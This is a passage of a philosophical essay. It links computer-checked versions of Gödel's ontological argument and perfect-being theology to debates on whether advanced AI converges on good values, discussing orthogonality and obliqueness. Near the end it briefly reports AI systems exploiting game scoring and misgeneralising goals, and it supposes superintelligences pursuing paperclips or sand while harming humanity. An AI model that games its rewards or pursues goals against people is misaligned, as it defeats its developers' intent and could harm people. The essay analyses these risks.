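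Since 2014, Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues have used computers to check these arguments. Their first surprise came when a program called Leo-II found that the axioms in the 1970 manuscript Gödel left among his papers contradict one another.

The mistake is in Gödel's definition of an essence, which doesn't require a thing to have its own essence. An impossible property implies every property, so by this definition it is an essence of everything. Nothing could then exist necessarily unless something had an impossible property, so necessary existence is itself impossible. It therefore also implies every property, including the original impossible one. By axiom 2 that property is positive, but Gödel's other axioms imply that it isn't. Scott had added the missing requirement without realising that the axioms' consistency depended on it.

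Benzmüller and Fuenmayor compared the later versions in *Computer-Supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019). Nitpick, the program that checked Gewirth's premises for contradictions, found that Scott's axioms can all be true in a situation with a single possible world and a single God-like being. It also found situations with two worlds and one being in which Anderson's or Fitting's axioms hold but something is true in only one of the worlds, which shows that those axioms don't lead to collapse. Deriving the collapse from Scott's axioms was one of the few steps that the software couldn't do without some human help.

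| Version | Main change | Consistent? | Modal collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's 1970 manuscript | None | No | Yes, since contradictory axioms imply everything |
| Scott | A thing must have its own essence | Yes | Yes |
| Benzmüller and Scott's alternative | Impossible properties no longer imply everything | Yes | Yes |
| Anderson | Some properties are neutral | Yes | No |
| Fitting | "Positive" describes groups of things | Yes | No |

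*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) repeats the work on Gödel's and Scott's versions in a different proof assistant. Both ways of removing the contradiction from Gödel's manuscript still lead to collapse.

The study of the three later versions also connects positive properties with a mathematical structure called an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a way of dividing groups into "large" and "small" ones that meets four conditions:

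- The group of everything is large, and the empty group is small.
- Any group that contains a large group is large.
- The overlap of two large groups is large.
- Of any group and everything outside it, exactly one is large.

Suppose there are three people, Ann, Ben and Cleo. If we call a group large when it has at least two members, the third condition fails, because Ann and Ben make a large group, and so do Ben and Cleo, but only Ben is in both. If we call a group large exactly when it includes Ann, all four conditions hold. With a finite number of things, the only way to get an ultrafilter is to pick one of them like this.

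In Scott's version, positive properties behave like large groups, and the God-like being plays Ann's role. A property is positive exactly when the God-like being has it.

Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes argued in 2026 that any theory with this structure must collapse. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller 2026) gives a counterexample with two possible worlds and one God-like being that exists in both. The positive properties in each world are the ones this being has there. We can suppose that the sparrow lands in only one of the worlds. The positive properties form an ultrafilter in both worlds, but there is no collapse. Axiom 4 fails because the property of existing while it is true that the sparrow landed is positive in only one world.

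Benzmüller also proves that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in every world, modal collapse is equivalent to axiom 4, which says that a property positive in one world is positive in all of them. The property of existing while *p* is true is positive in exactly the worlds where *p* is true. So if axiom 4 holds, whatever is true in one world is true in all of them.

So the collapse comes from requiring both that every property or its opposite be positive and that the same properties be positive in every world. Anderson drops the first requirement, and Benzmüller's example does without the second. Koons and Fitting keep both requirements but restrict what the requirements apply to.

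Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller argue that the versions repaired to avoid the collapse can give us a "smaller" God, because fewer properties count as positive. Gödel wanted God to be an absolute maximum. In his later paper, Benzmüller points out that the God of Anderson's and Fitting's versions still has every property that counts as positive, but he accepts that a theory could achieve this by counting fewer properties as positive.

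### Does a perfect being have to choose the best?

There is a simpler route to modal collapse, which doesn't need any strange properties. Leibniz, whom Gödel studied closely, believed that God had created the best of all possible worlds. This suggests the following argument:

1. God exists in every possible world, and is all-powerful and perfectly good in each.
2. A being like that always creates the best world.
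3. It is a necessary truth which world is best.
4. So the best world, down to the last sparrow, is the only one there could have been.

Leibniz tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that other worlds are possible in themselves, because their descriptions contain no contradiction, and that God's reasons incline without necessitating. A perfectly honest guest is physically able to steal the spoons, but if she is perfectly honest in every possible world, there is no possible world in which she steals them. Similarly, if God would never choose the other worlds, it is hard to see how any of them could have been actual.

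Swinburne's argument for God's goodness would lead to the same trouble if he didn't allow for cases with no best action, such as deciding how many stars to create.

Robert Adams made a similar point about whole worlds in *Must God Create the Best?* (1972). He saw no good reason to think there is a best possible world, since for every world there might be a better one. He also argued that God needn't create the best world even if there is one. Creatures who never exist can't complain that God passed them over, and a gracious God might love creatures without first checking that they were the best available. (Adams later noticed the odd result about impossible properties in Gödel's manuscript, though he didn't describe it as a contradiction.)

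In *Can God Be Free?* (2004), William Rowe replied that theists face a dilemma. If there is a best world, God has to create it, so God isn't free and we have no reason to be thankful. If there is no best world, then whatever God creates, a better being could have created something better, so God isn't perfectly good.

The second half of the dilemma is less convincing. Suppose a fairy offers to give a hospital any sum a woman names. Whatever she says, she could have said more, so it would be unfair to blame her for not naming the largest sum. We could still blame her for saying "five pounds". Without a best option, she can't have a duty to choose the best, but she can have a duty to choose something good enough, and many answers would satisfy that duty.

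Gödel's argument has a related difficulty about infinite series. Consider the properties of being greater than 1, greater than 2, greater than 3 and so on. For any two of these properties, or any million, there is a whole number that has them, but no whole number has them all. Benzmüller uses the whole numbers to build an ultrafilter of positive properties without a God-like being. Gödel's corrected axioms all hold in this example if the axiom about combining positive properties covers only two at a time. Gödel excluded such cases with a footnote extending that axiom to any number of properties. Without something like the footnote, it doesn't follow that anything could have every positive property.

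### An analogy with ideal agents

Benzmüller has suggested that Gödel's argument need not be about God. In *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer*, he gives a three-axiom version that avoids modal collapse, and considers replacing "positive" with "rational" and "God-like" with "maximally rational". The conclusion would then be that a maximally rational being necessarily exists. But the axioms don't specify which properties are rational, so nothing follows about what this being would value.

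Gödel's problem suggests an analogy with arguments about what reason requires of ideal agents, but nothing about agents follows from his axioms.

| Gödel's argument | Ideal agents |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of any property and its opposite is positive. | Reason ranks one of any two options above the other. |
| The same properties are positive in every possible world. | The ranking is the same for every ideal agent in the same situation. |
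| Every truth is necessary. | In the same situation, every ideal agent does the same thing. |

Suppose two ideal agents each have a free Saturday and could garden, play the cello or read. If reason ranks every pair of options and both agents follow it, both will choose the same activity. If reason ranks final goals in the same way, they will also care about the same things, and no taste or project will be optional.

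This is milder than modal collapse, because situations could still have been different. The sparrow may or may not land, and an ideal agent may act differently depending on whether it does. The two collapses coincide only if a single agent controls everything, as Leibniz's God does.

Reason might also leave ties and gaps. Two options are tied when they are equally good, and there is a gap when neither is better but they aren't equal. Suppose Ida can't rank an evening at the opera against a football match. If the two were tied, adding a free drink to the opera ticket would make the opera better than the match, so if she still can't rank them with the drink included, there is a gap.

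When reason leaves enough ties and gaps, ideal agents share limits but differ in other ways. An agent facing ten decisions with four options each can make them in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. If reason ranks all the options in each decision without ties, only one of those ways is open to an ideal agent. If reason rules out only one option in each decision, 59,049 remain.

However, gaps in an agent's ranking can leave it worse off. Ida might swap an opera ticket that comes with a free drink for a football ticket, and then swap the football ticket for an opera ticket without the drink. Neither swap was clearly a mistake, but she has lost the drink and gained nothing. Someone might conclude that an ideal agent must rank everything.

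But Ida can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave away, or by deciding that she is an opera person. Even if every ideal agent needs a complete ranking, its own tastes can fill in what reason leaves open, and another agent's tastes can fill it in differently.

A defender of a complete ranking could reply that tastes are part of a person's situation. Perhaps a cello lover has most reason to play the cello and a keen gardener has most reason to garden, so nobody has to give up what they enjoy. This is sensible for hobbies, but if every final goal counts as part of the situation, a superintelligence that loves counting sand may have most reason to count sand. To reach a substantial conclusion about shared values, the defender has to say that reason overrides at least some goals, whatever the agent wants.

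### Do the convergence arguments collapse?

The argument from moral knowledge doesn't lead to collapse in its basic form, because a superintelligence with some motivation to do right can still have many other motives. The risk appears when someone tries to make the argument more reassuring by claiming that the moral motive always overrides the others.

Whether reason fixes everything then depends on what morality requires. On the simplest utilitarian view, we should always do whatever produces the most good. An hour spent collecting stamps could usually be put to better use, so an ideal agent would collect them only if it needed a rest. Most people think morality is less demanding. On this view, it forbids cruelty and sometimes requires us to help, but it doesn't tell us which hobby to take up. The argument's premises are compatible with both views.

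Swinburne's God has trouble choosing between equally good options, because it has no brute preferences to break the tie. Leibniz thought God couldn't make such a choice, since there would be no sufficient reason for it. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke answered that God could simply choose. Whoever was right, an agent with a few brute preferences would find these choices easier, so it isn't obvious that an ideal agent should have none.

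Gewirth's argument, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked by computer, leaves agents more freedom to choose their goals. Rights rule out some actions without ranking all the others, so agents who garden, play the cello or count grains of sand could all respect them.

Smith's argument is closer to collapse, because his ideal agent wants both to help others and not to interfere with them. An agent can nearly always do more to help. A person soon runs out of time, money and energy, but a superintelligence would have far more to give. If its desire to help outweighed everything else, it might never pursue a project of its own. Smith can avoid this by limiting how much help the ideal agent wants to give, but he would need a reason for the limit.

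Alexander's merged pact would leave its members with no differences in values, but those shared values would depend on who had joined, so reason alone wouldn't have fixed them.

### The price of complete agreement

Sobel's result is a serious objection to Gödel because we are surer that the sparrow might not have landed than we are of any axiom about positive properties. We have no equally strong reason to think that ideal agents could differ in their hobbies. Good calculators all give the same answer to a sum, and nobody finds this disturbing. A strict utilitarian might say that ideal agents would likewise agree about how to spend their Saturdays, because that question also has one right answer.

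So collapse makes the strongest form of convergence very hard to defend, though it doesn't refute convergence itself. Anyone who thinks reason fixes all of an ideal agent's values has to show that reason ranks gardening against the cello, and every other harmless pursuit against every other. A possible ideal agent with one optional hobby would be a counterexample, and such an agent is much easier to believe in than a superintelligence that cares only about sand. None of the convergence arguments comes close to giving such a complete ranking.

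Gödel's critics suggest a weaker position. A defender of convergence can't follow Benzmüller and let the ranking vary freely, because the claim is that reason requires the same things of everyone. The defender can instead follow Anderson and hold that reason leaves many choices open. Ideal agents would then share certain limits and differ within them. This is probably closer to what most people hope for, since they want a superintelligence not to harm them and don't mind what music it likes.

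The defender still has to show that reason supplies these limits, because avoiding collapse doesn't make a claim true. The limits also have to be demanding enough. If reason forbids harming people but never requires helping them, a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone, turn the rest of the galaxy into paperclips and decline to tell us how to cure cancer.

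## What is built into "perfect", "ideal" and "sufficiently advanced"?

"Ideal" and "advanced" sound like words for ability, but they can also include moral standards. Someone looking for limits that reason places on what advanced agents can want might argue that an ideal agent wouldn't torture anyone, or that a sufficiently advanced one would understand why it shouldn't. If the words already include moral standards, it is no surprise that the argument reaches a moral conclusion. The word "perfect" has caused the same problem in theology.

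### Working out what a perfect being is like

Perfect-being theologians try to work out God's attributes from the premise that God is the greatest possible being. For each property, they ask whether God would be greater with it or without it. Knowing everything seems greater than knowing a lot, for example, so God must know everything. Most of them also conclude that God is all-powerful and perfectly good.

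Leibniz saw that before we conclude anything about a being with every perfection, we have to show that the perfections are compatible. A traveller may want a suitcase that holds the most and takes up the least space, but no suitcase can do both. Leibniz argued that perfections cannot conflict because they are simple, positive qualities, and none contains the denial of another. This is doubtful, because being red all over and being green all over both seem simple and positive, yet nothing can be both.

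Critics have alleged many conflicts among God's attributes, and Nagasawa (2008), in *A New Defence of Anselmian Theism*, sorts them into three types:

- A single attribute may make no sense. If God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift, there is something God can't lift, and if not, there is something God can't make.
- Two attributes may conflict. A perfectly good God couldn't do wrong, but an all-powerful God could presumably do anything a human can.
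- The attributes may conflict with a fact about the world, such as the existence of suffering.

### Does "greatest possible" tell us anything?

Even if the perfections are compatible, the philosopher Jeff Speaks doubts that the phrase "greatest possible being" can tell us what they are. Speaks, in *The Method of Perfect Being Theology*, examines an argument by Brian Leftow that God must explain all necessary truths. For any property F, arguments of this type run:

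1. God is the greatest possible being.
2. God can be F.
3. God would be greater with F than without it.
4. So God is F.

The argument depends on line 2. Descartes wondered whether God could have made a circle whose radii weren't all equal. That power would be impressive, but this doesn't show that God has it.

Line 2 nearly establishes the conclusion by itself. God is presumably the greatest possible being in every possible world, so there can't be a world where God lacks F and is therefore less great. This means God has F in every world or in none, so anyone who grants that God can be F has already granted that God is F. Speaks (2016), in *Perfect Being Theology and Modal Truth*, calls the rest of the argument an idle wheel.

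A premise can be equivalent to a conclusion and still be good evidence for it, as Kvanvig (2019) points out in *The Greatest Possible Being*, a review of Speaks's book of that name. For instance, a number is divisible by 9 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 9, and adding the digits is easier than dividing. So perfect-being theology could survive if we had some way to learn that God can be F before knowing that God is F.

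Leftow (2023), in *Conceivability and perfect being theology*, suggests a way to gain evidence that an idea is possible. Imagine a prisoner facing three doors, any of which may hide a tiger. If all eight possible arrangements are equally likely, the chance that there are no tigers is one in eight, but it rises to a half once the prisoner has opened two doors and found no tiger. Similarly, each time we look for something impossible in an idea and don't find it, we have more reason to think the idea is possible. Leftow adds that this works only where we would probably notice the problem if there were one. We can't easily be confident of that with minds far above our own, and in any case we find no contradiction in the sand-counter either.

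Speaks also considers a version on which God has a property if anything with it is greater than an otherwise identical thing without it. But an animal whose nervous system works well is surely greater than an otherwise identical animal whose nervous system doesn't, and nobody concludes that God has a nervous system. Likewise, compassion may improve every human who has it, but that doesn't show that the best possible agent would have it, because the comparison covers only agents that can be compassionate or callous.

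### A perfect being that doesn't have to help

Swinburne argued that an all-knowing and perfectly free God would always do what is morally best. Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, accepts that if there were truths about what is morally best for God to do, God would act on them. But he thinks there are no such truths, and that an absolutely perfect being needn't promote the welfare of its creatures.

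Murphy distinguishes requiring reasons from justifying ones. A promise to meet a friend gives you a requiring reason to go, so you need a reason not to. The pleasure of painting a watercolour gives you only a justifying reason, which would make sense of your painting one, but you don't need an excuse if you don't. Murphy thinks the welfare of creatures gives God only justifying reasons, so God can help them but needs no excuse for not helping.

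To show why God's reasons might differ from ours, he goes through the main explanations of why humans ought to look after one another:

- Followers of Hobbes point out that people are vulnerable and depend on each other.
- Followers of Hume appeal to feelings and dispositions that don't come from reason.
- Some followers of Kant argue that each of us is only one person among others.
- Followers of Aristotle appeal to what makes someone excellent as a human being.

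None of these explanations fits God. Most of them might not fit a superintelligence either, since it wouldn't be human, might not need anyone and might have no sympathies. But it would still be one agent among others, so the Kantian explanation might apply to it. Murphy also relies on God being the source of all the goodness in creatures, which no machine would be. So his argument doesn't show that a superintelligence would be free to ignore us.

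Murphy's point about agency applies better to superintelligence. Swinburne thinks God must have human moral excellence to a higher degree. He argues that a doctor on whom a patient's life depends entirely has a stronger duty than one whose mistakes would hardly matter, and that everything depends on God. Murphy replies that some excellences presuppose a limitation. Speed is an excellence in a cheetah only because a cheetah is in one place and has to get to another. Murphy thinks moral goodness may also presuppose a limitation but agency doesn't, so God is a perfect agent. This implies only that God acts perfectly on whatever reasons God has, and doesn't tell us what those reasons are.

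Swinburne finds it obvious that a perfect being wouldn't let its creatures suffer for no good reason. Wilson describes an example by the philosopher Erik Wielenberg that makes this hard to deny. To produce a beautiful light show followed by a symphony, a being creates a few humans who live short, excruciating lives. (Murphy suggests that a perfect being might create only for the sake of some creature, which would rule this out.) Most of us would refuse to call such a being perfect. That may be the right way to use the word, but then we can't also use "perfect" as a neutral starting point and claim to have discovered that perfect beings are kind.

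Wilson objects that a God who isn't required to help may still be certain to help. A grandmother doesn't have to give her grandson the last biscuit, but we can predict that she will. To make such a prediction about a machine, we would have to know what motivates it, and the term "perfect agent" doesn't specify that.

### The best combination, whatever that is

Nagasawa answers all the alleged conflicts among God's attributes by defining God as having the best *compatible* combination of knowledge, power and goodness, which need not include the maximum of each. On this definition, if someone proved that nothing could know every truth, God would not know everything but would still be the greatest possible being. God might also know less than some other possible being, as long as God was greater overall.

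The drawback is that we no longer know what the combination contains. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Nagasawa's later book, *Maximal God*, says that "all bets are off" because the best combination might include perfect goodness, unlimited power, or necessary existence, but nothing guarantees any of them. There might also be several equally good combinations, and so several gods.

Suppose only two beings are possible, one that scores 10 for power and 6 for goodness, and another that scores 7 for power and 9 for goodness. If the two qualities count equally, both beings score 16 and neither is the greatest. If goodness counts double, the second wins 25 to 22, and if power counts double, the first wins 26 to 23. So we need a view about how much goodness matters relative to power before we can say which being is greatest.

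The greatest possible being might not be very impressive, either. Speaks (2017), in *Permissible Tinkering with the Concept of God*, asks when revising the idea of God weakens it too much, and criticises the answer that any revision is fine if God remains the greatest possible being. Kvanvig repeats an example from Speaks's book in which there is no God, the basketball player Michael Jordan is the greatest being that exists, and nothing could have existed except what does. Jordan would then be the greatest possible being, but he wouldn't be God.

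Barta (2023) applies the compatibility problem to machines in a draft paper, *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI that is as capable, as knowledgeable and as well aligned with human values as physics allows, and suggests that no machine could be all three. For example, gaining the last piece of knowledge might require an experiment that destroys the experimenter. Barta assumes such trade-offs by default and doesn't show that they occur, so his case only illustrates the problem. A superintelligence could also fall far short of every physical limit and never face these trade-offs.

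Morriston (2001), in *Omnipotence and the Anselmian God*, distinguishes how much power the best possible God would have from how much power a being needs to be all-powerful. Similarly, we may learn very little about the most powerful superintelligence, or the one that somebody builds, from a description of the best possible one.

### Three meanings of "ideal agent"

People who reason about ideal agents can have quite different things in mind.

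| An ideal agent is one that ... | Does it care about others? | Must a superintelligence come close to this? |
|---|---|---|
| is as good as possible at getting what it wants | Only if that is among the things it wants | Yes, more or less by definition |
| responds perfectly to every reason it has | Only if other people's welfare gives it strong enough reasons | No |
| is as admirable as an agent can be | Yes, by most people's standards | No |

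The top row of the table describes a superintelligence fairly well but does not imply kindness. The bottom row does, but we have no reason to expect that a superintelligence would fit it. This is why it is tempting to slide from one row to another.

The middle row is harder to judge because it sounds neutral. Philosophers who think that anyone's suffering gives every agent a reason to help will say that an agent that responds perfectly to reasons helps. Those who think an agent's reasons depend on what it wants will expect a perfectly responsive sand-counter to count sand. Both groups can accept the same description of an ideal agent, so the description can't settle their disagreement. Smith tried to avoid this problem by starting only from an agent's abilities, but he then had to add the overriding desires that an ideal agent would have.

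### How advanced is "sufficiently advanced"?

Suppose someone claims that every sufficiently advanced agent is kind, and a critic points to a brilliant but cruel agent. The defender can answer that it wasn't advanced enough, and can say the same of an agent ten times as capable and just as cruel.

This isn't always cheating. "Water boils if you heat it sufficiently" is a perfectly good claim, because we can say how hot the water has to be and measure the temperature without checking whether it is boiling. The claim about kindness says that there is some level of ability, N, above which every possible agent is kind:

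There is an N such that, for every possible agent, if its ability is above N, it is kind.

No single cruel agent refutes this, since N might be higher than that agent's ability. A critic needs possible cruel agents above every level. Armstrong's recipe helps because it doesn't depend on a particular level. If we can always swap a machine's kindness score for a count of sand grains, then for every kind agent of this design there is an unkind one at the same level.

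A defender can protect the claim from counterexamples in two ways, but both make it useless. One is to set N so high that physics allows nothing to reach it. The claim that every agent above N is kind is then true only because there are no such agents. The other is to count kindness as part of being advanced. A cruel machine then doesn't count as advanced, however capable it is, but we have just as much reason to fear it.

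Nagasawa considers the similar objection that his own view lowers God's attributes whenever a new argument against them appears. He answers that God's attributes stay the same and only our understanding of them changes. A defender of convergence could likewise say that N has always been fixed and we are gradually discovering where it is. This reply is coherent, but it gives no reassurance about the next machine anyone builds, which might be below N. For the claim to be worth testing, its defender has to say in advance roughly where N is, and measure ability by things like forecasting and engineering, without counting good behaviour as ability.

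### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

People who warn about AI also rely on a flexible word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct their usual argument like this:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

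Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In line 1 it means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities or something beyond it. In line 2 it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

They then ask whether either meaning works in both lines. Humans have general intelligence and sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them, so it isn't obvious that a generally intelligent machine could have just any goal. Instrumental intelligence fits line 2, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it is enough for line 1. An ordinary chess program deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look at its wider situation and notice, for instance, that it needs electricity. A person who can take that wider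 view can also notice that a game against a small child isn't really about winning.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to the usual story, it can work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and it should therefore avoid doing so. They find it arbitrary to suppose that it could reach the first kind of conclusion but not the second.

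In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence in both lines. A machine with enough skill at reaching goals would think about its power supply, human psychology and ethics whenever this helped. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to believe that it is.

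The machine could also consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "likely to lose games of Go", it may conclude that it wouldn't be. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad and do it anyway, because it cares only about Go.

This seems to answer the charge of equivocation. Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous machine would have to think broadly, but it could think about a moral claim without acting on it, as the example of the professor of ethics who doesn't care about morality showed. They consider a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation, and reply that this possibility needs its own defence and that such a machine may have no motivation at all, and so may not be dangerous. But a machine can lack *moral* motivation and still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

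Häggström's answer doesn't prove line 2, however. He accepts that line 2 would fail if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truth and would then have to act on it, a condition he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it is true but doesn't rule it out, and he points out that line 3 concerns a risk. Uncertainty about the Tall Order reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

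### Is orthogonality true by definition too?

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip-maker couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström replied that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

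This looks a lot like raising the threshold. A believer in convergence can say that any cruel machine wasn't really advanced, just as a believer in orthogonality can say that any machine that reforms never really had the bad goal. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity" in his reply, because it assumes that stable final goals of this type are possible.

(He does allow goals to change under pressure. Suppose a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip-maker should accept, because that is how to get the most paperclips.)

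If "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals, as it roughly does for Bostrom, part of the orthogonality thesis is trivial, because the definition doesn't include having any particular goal. But the thesis also says that for more or less any goal there could be an agent that is extremely good at pursuing it, and this doesn't follow from the definition. Similarly, the definition of running speed doesn't mention size, but it doesn't follow that an animal as big as an elephant could run as fast as a cheetah. The thesis still needs an argument that great intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Armstrong offers one.

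Even if nearly every combination is possible, we can ask whether it would last. Häggström takes up a suggestion of Armstrong's and imagines all possible goals as points in a space, with an AI's goal moving through the space as the AI learns and reflects. There are several ways this could go:

- Goals might stay more or less where they started, as the orthogonality thesis suggests.
- They might all end up at one point, the goal that morality prescribes. This is what the Moral Realism Tall Order implies, though Häggström notes that there could be several end points if morality leaves some ties.
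- They might end up at one of a limited number of points, depending on where they began.
- They might never settle.

Rain stays where it falls on flat ground, runs to the same lake in a single basin, and collects in the nearest valley in hilly country. If goals behave like rain in hilly country, people who build an AI don't have to get its goal exactly right, but they do have to start it in the right valley.

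We can't learn which landscape we are in from definitions. If a machine built to make paperclips starts to protect ecosystems as it becomes more capable, we can say that its goal changed or that we misdescribed its original goal, but its behaviour changed either way. To find out how common such changes are and where they lead, we would have to describe systems' goals in advance and then observe what the systems pursue as they become more capable.

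## Which versions of the orthogonality thesis are left, and what do AI systems show?

Researchers have begun to measure what AI systems seem to prefer and how this changes as the systems become more capable. Whether their results support the orthogonality thesis depends on what we mean by it, because people use the name for at least four claims:

1. A superintelligence with bad goals is possible.
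2. A superintelligence with almost any goal is possible.
3. A superintelligence with one goal needn't be more complicated or less efficient than a superintelligence with another, unless the goal itself is harder to achieve.
4. If people build superintelligences in roughly the way they build AI now, those systems are likely to have bad goals.

Bostrom's thesis is that almost any goal is possible. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, calls this the weak form and the claim about efficiency the strong form. He imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we wouldn't forget to grow food in the meantime. According to the strong form, a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well as an equally intelligent mind that made them for money. The strong form would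 be false if the first mind needed a blind spot to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it worse at planning.

The strong form is about how well such a mind would work, not how easily engineers could produce one. Training a machine to count sand might be much easier than training one to be fair, even if the finished machines would be equally good at planning.

A proof that every superintelligence must be good would refute all four claims. A proof that every superintelligence must love mathematics would refute only the weak and strong forms, because such a superintelligence could still be cruel.

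Refuting convergence takes only one counterexample, which shows only that bad goals are possible. Similarly, one white tiger refutes the claim that all tigers are orange, but it doesn't show that tigers could be almost any colour, that a green one would be as healthy as an orange one, or that the next tiger will be white. Armstrong's recipe also supports the weak form, because it works for any goal that a machine can score, but it doesn't show which machines people will build.

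Yudkowsky also appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions, which gives that many chances for at least one mind to have a given property. He admits that this argument is very generic. It doesn't work if no mind could have the property, and it doesn't show which minds are likely.

### Goals that change as a mind learns

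The AI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form and the opposite view that all agents' final goals converge as they become more intelligent. Taylor calls the alternative "obliqueness", after a slanted line. On this view, becoming more intelligent tends to change what an agent values, but two agents that do so needn't end up with the same values.

One reason is that agents describe their goals in terms of what they think the world contains, and they revise that description as they learn. Suppose a machine wants there to be as much phlogiston as possible, a substance that chemists once thought burning objects released. When the machine learns that phlogiston doesn't exist, it has to reinterpret its goal. It might decide that it really wanted plenty of unburnt wood, or that it wanted fewer fires. Chemistry doesn't determine which interpretation is right, so two such machines could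 adopt different goals.

This is a good reason to doubt that goals stay fixed while beliefs improve. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's strong form. A superintelligence paid to conserve phlogiston would have the same problem, so the difficulty comes from the goal, which the strong form allows for.

Taylor also argues that intelligence pushes agents towards consistent preferences, since inconsistent ones can lead to pointless losses. Great intelligence would therefore be awkward to combine with badly muddled goals. But preferences about sand can be perfectly consistent, so this pressure doesn't favour kindness.

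The most technical of Taylor's arguments uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Some statements can't be proved or disproved from the chosen axioms, and the method can settle on different probabilities for those. Even so, it keeps adjusting them to fit the other probabilities it assigns. If values are like this, we can't divide a mind into beliefs that improve with thought and goals that thought doesn't change. That is a big assumption, and Taylor doesn't claim to have a rigorous proof.

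If obliqueness is true, an AI could still have bad goals. Obliqueness matters more for prediction, because people who build an AI should then expect its values to change as it learns, and will want to know in which direction.

### Does learning to think include learning to care?

Peter Railton suggests that moral and general learning depend on each other, which would give a hopeful answer. In a passage Dung quotes, he writes that an intelligent machine's moral responsiveness might then be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits.

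If removing the moral part of a mind damaged the rest, the strong form would be false, because minds with bad goals would be less capable than minds with good ones. Bad goals would still be possible, but less likely in very capable systems.

Dung replies that moral understanding needn't motivate, as with the professor of ethics who doesn't care about morality. He also draws on machine learning. Developers train most advanced AI systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns to do whatever earns it a numerical reward. They choose the rule for giving rewards, and Dung argues that they can train a system to excel at earning rewards under almost any rule. Some systems have learned to exploit a flaw in a video game's scoring, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely to collect points.

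The circling player shows that a system can be skilled at a video game without having sensible goals, but Railton's claim is about general intelligence. Dung accepts that it is an open question whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that solves a wide range of complex real-world problems. The goal a system acquires can also differ from the reward, as it did in the system that learned to collect keys when researchers wanted it to open chests. So Dung's reply gives some support to the claim that bad goals are possible, but it doesn't show how likely they are in a system with general intelligence.

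AI systems do mix moral judgement with other abilities, though not in a very encouraging way. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compares people's and language models' ratings of sentences. People's ratings of how moral and how grammatical the sentences were had almost no connection, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 means a perfect match. But most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, rated sentences as morally worse when they contained more grammatical mistakes. The closed models did not.

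In both types of model, ratings of moral value also correlated with ratings of economic value (0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B). So different kinds of learning can affect one another, but ratings that confuse moral value with economic value are poor evidence for Railton's hopeful version. Ratings also don't show what motivates a model, so this result has little bearing on whether bad goals are possible or likely.

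### Do machines inherit our values?

Another argument for a tendency towards good values begins with where values come from. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces them to living things' need to keep themselves alive. An animal that tested every bitter berry for poison by eating it would soon die, so evolution has given animals a dislike of bitter tastes, which steers them away from the danger in advance. Heylighen thinks human values developed from a huge collection of such shortcuts.

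Language models learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it, and Heylighen thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If someone types "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is what people usually write. For this reason he denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. In his view, a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. He also concludes that language models have no drive of their own to survive or dominate, because they don't have to keep themselves alive.

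Heylighen also argues that no machine could be both highly intelligent and devoted to a single goal. If a chess game lasts 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, far too many to examine. Ordinary life offers even more possibilities. He thinks an agent needs many values to judge what is relevant, and that a pure paperclip-maker would get lost in an endless list of possible obstacles, from termites to sunspots.

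But chess is a counterexample. The best chess programs aim only to win, and they beat every human without examining every sequence of moves, because they are good at finding the ones worth considering. A sense of what is relevant doesn't have to be moral. A burglar also notices what matters for his purposes and ignores the rest.

Heylighen's point about inheritance is stronger because it concerns what is likely. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing, not a mind chosen at random, so familiar human concerns are more likely than a passion for sand. However, people have also written a great deal about revenge, conquest and fraud, and a model has to learn about those too to predict the text. Developers then train their models further, which can weaken or replace what the models inherited.

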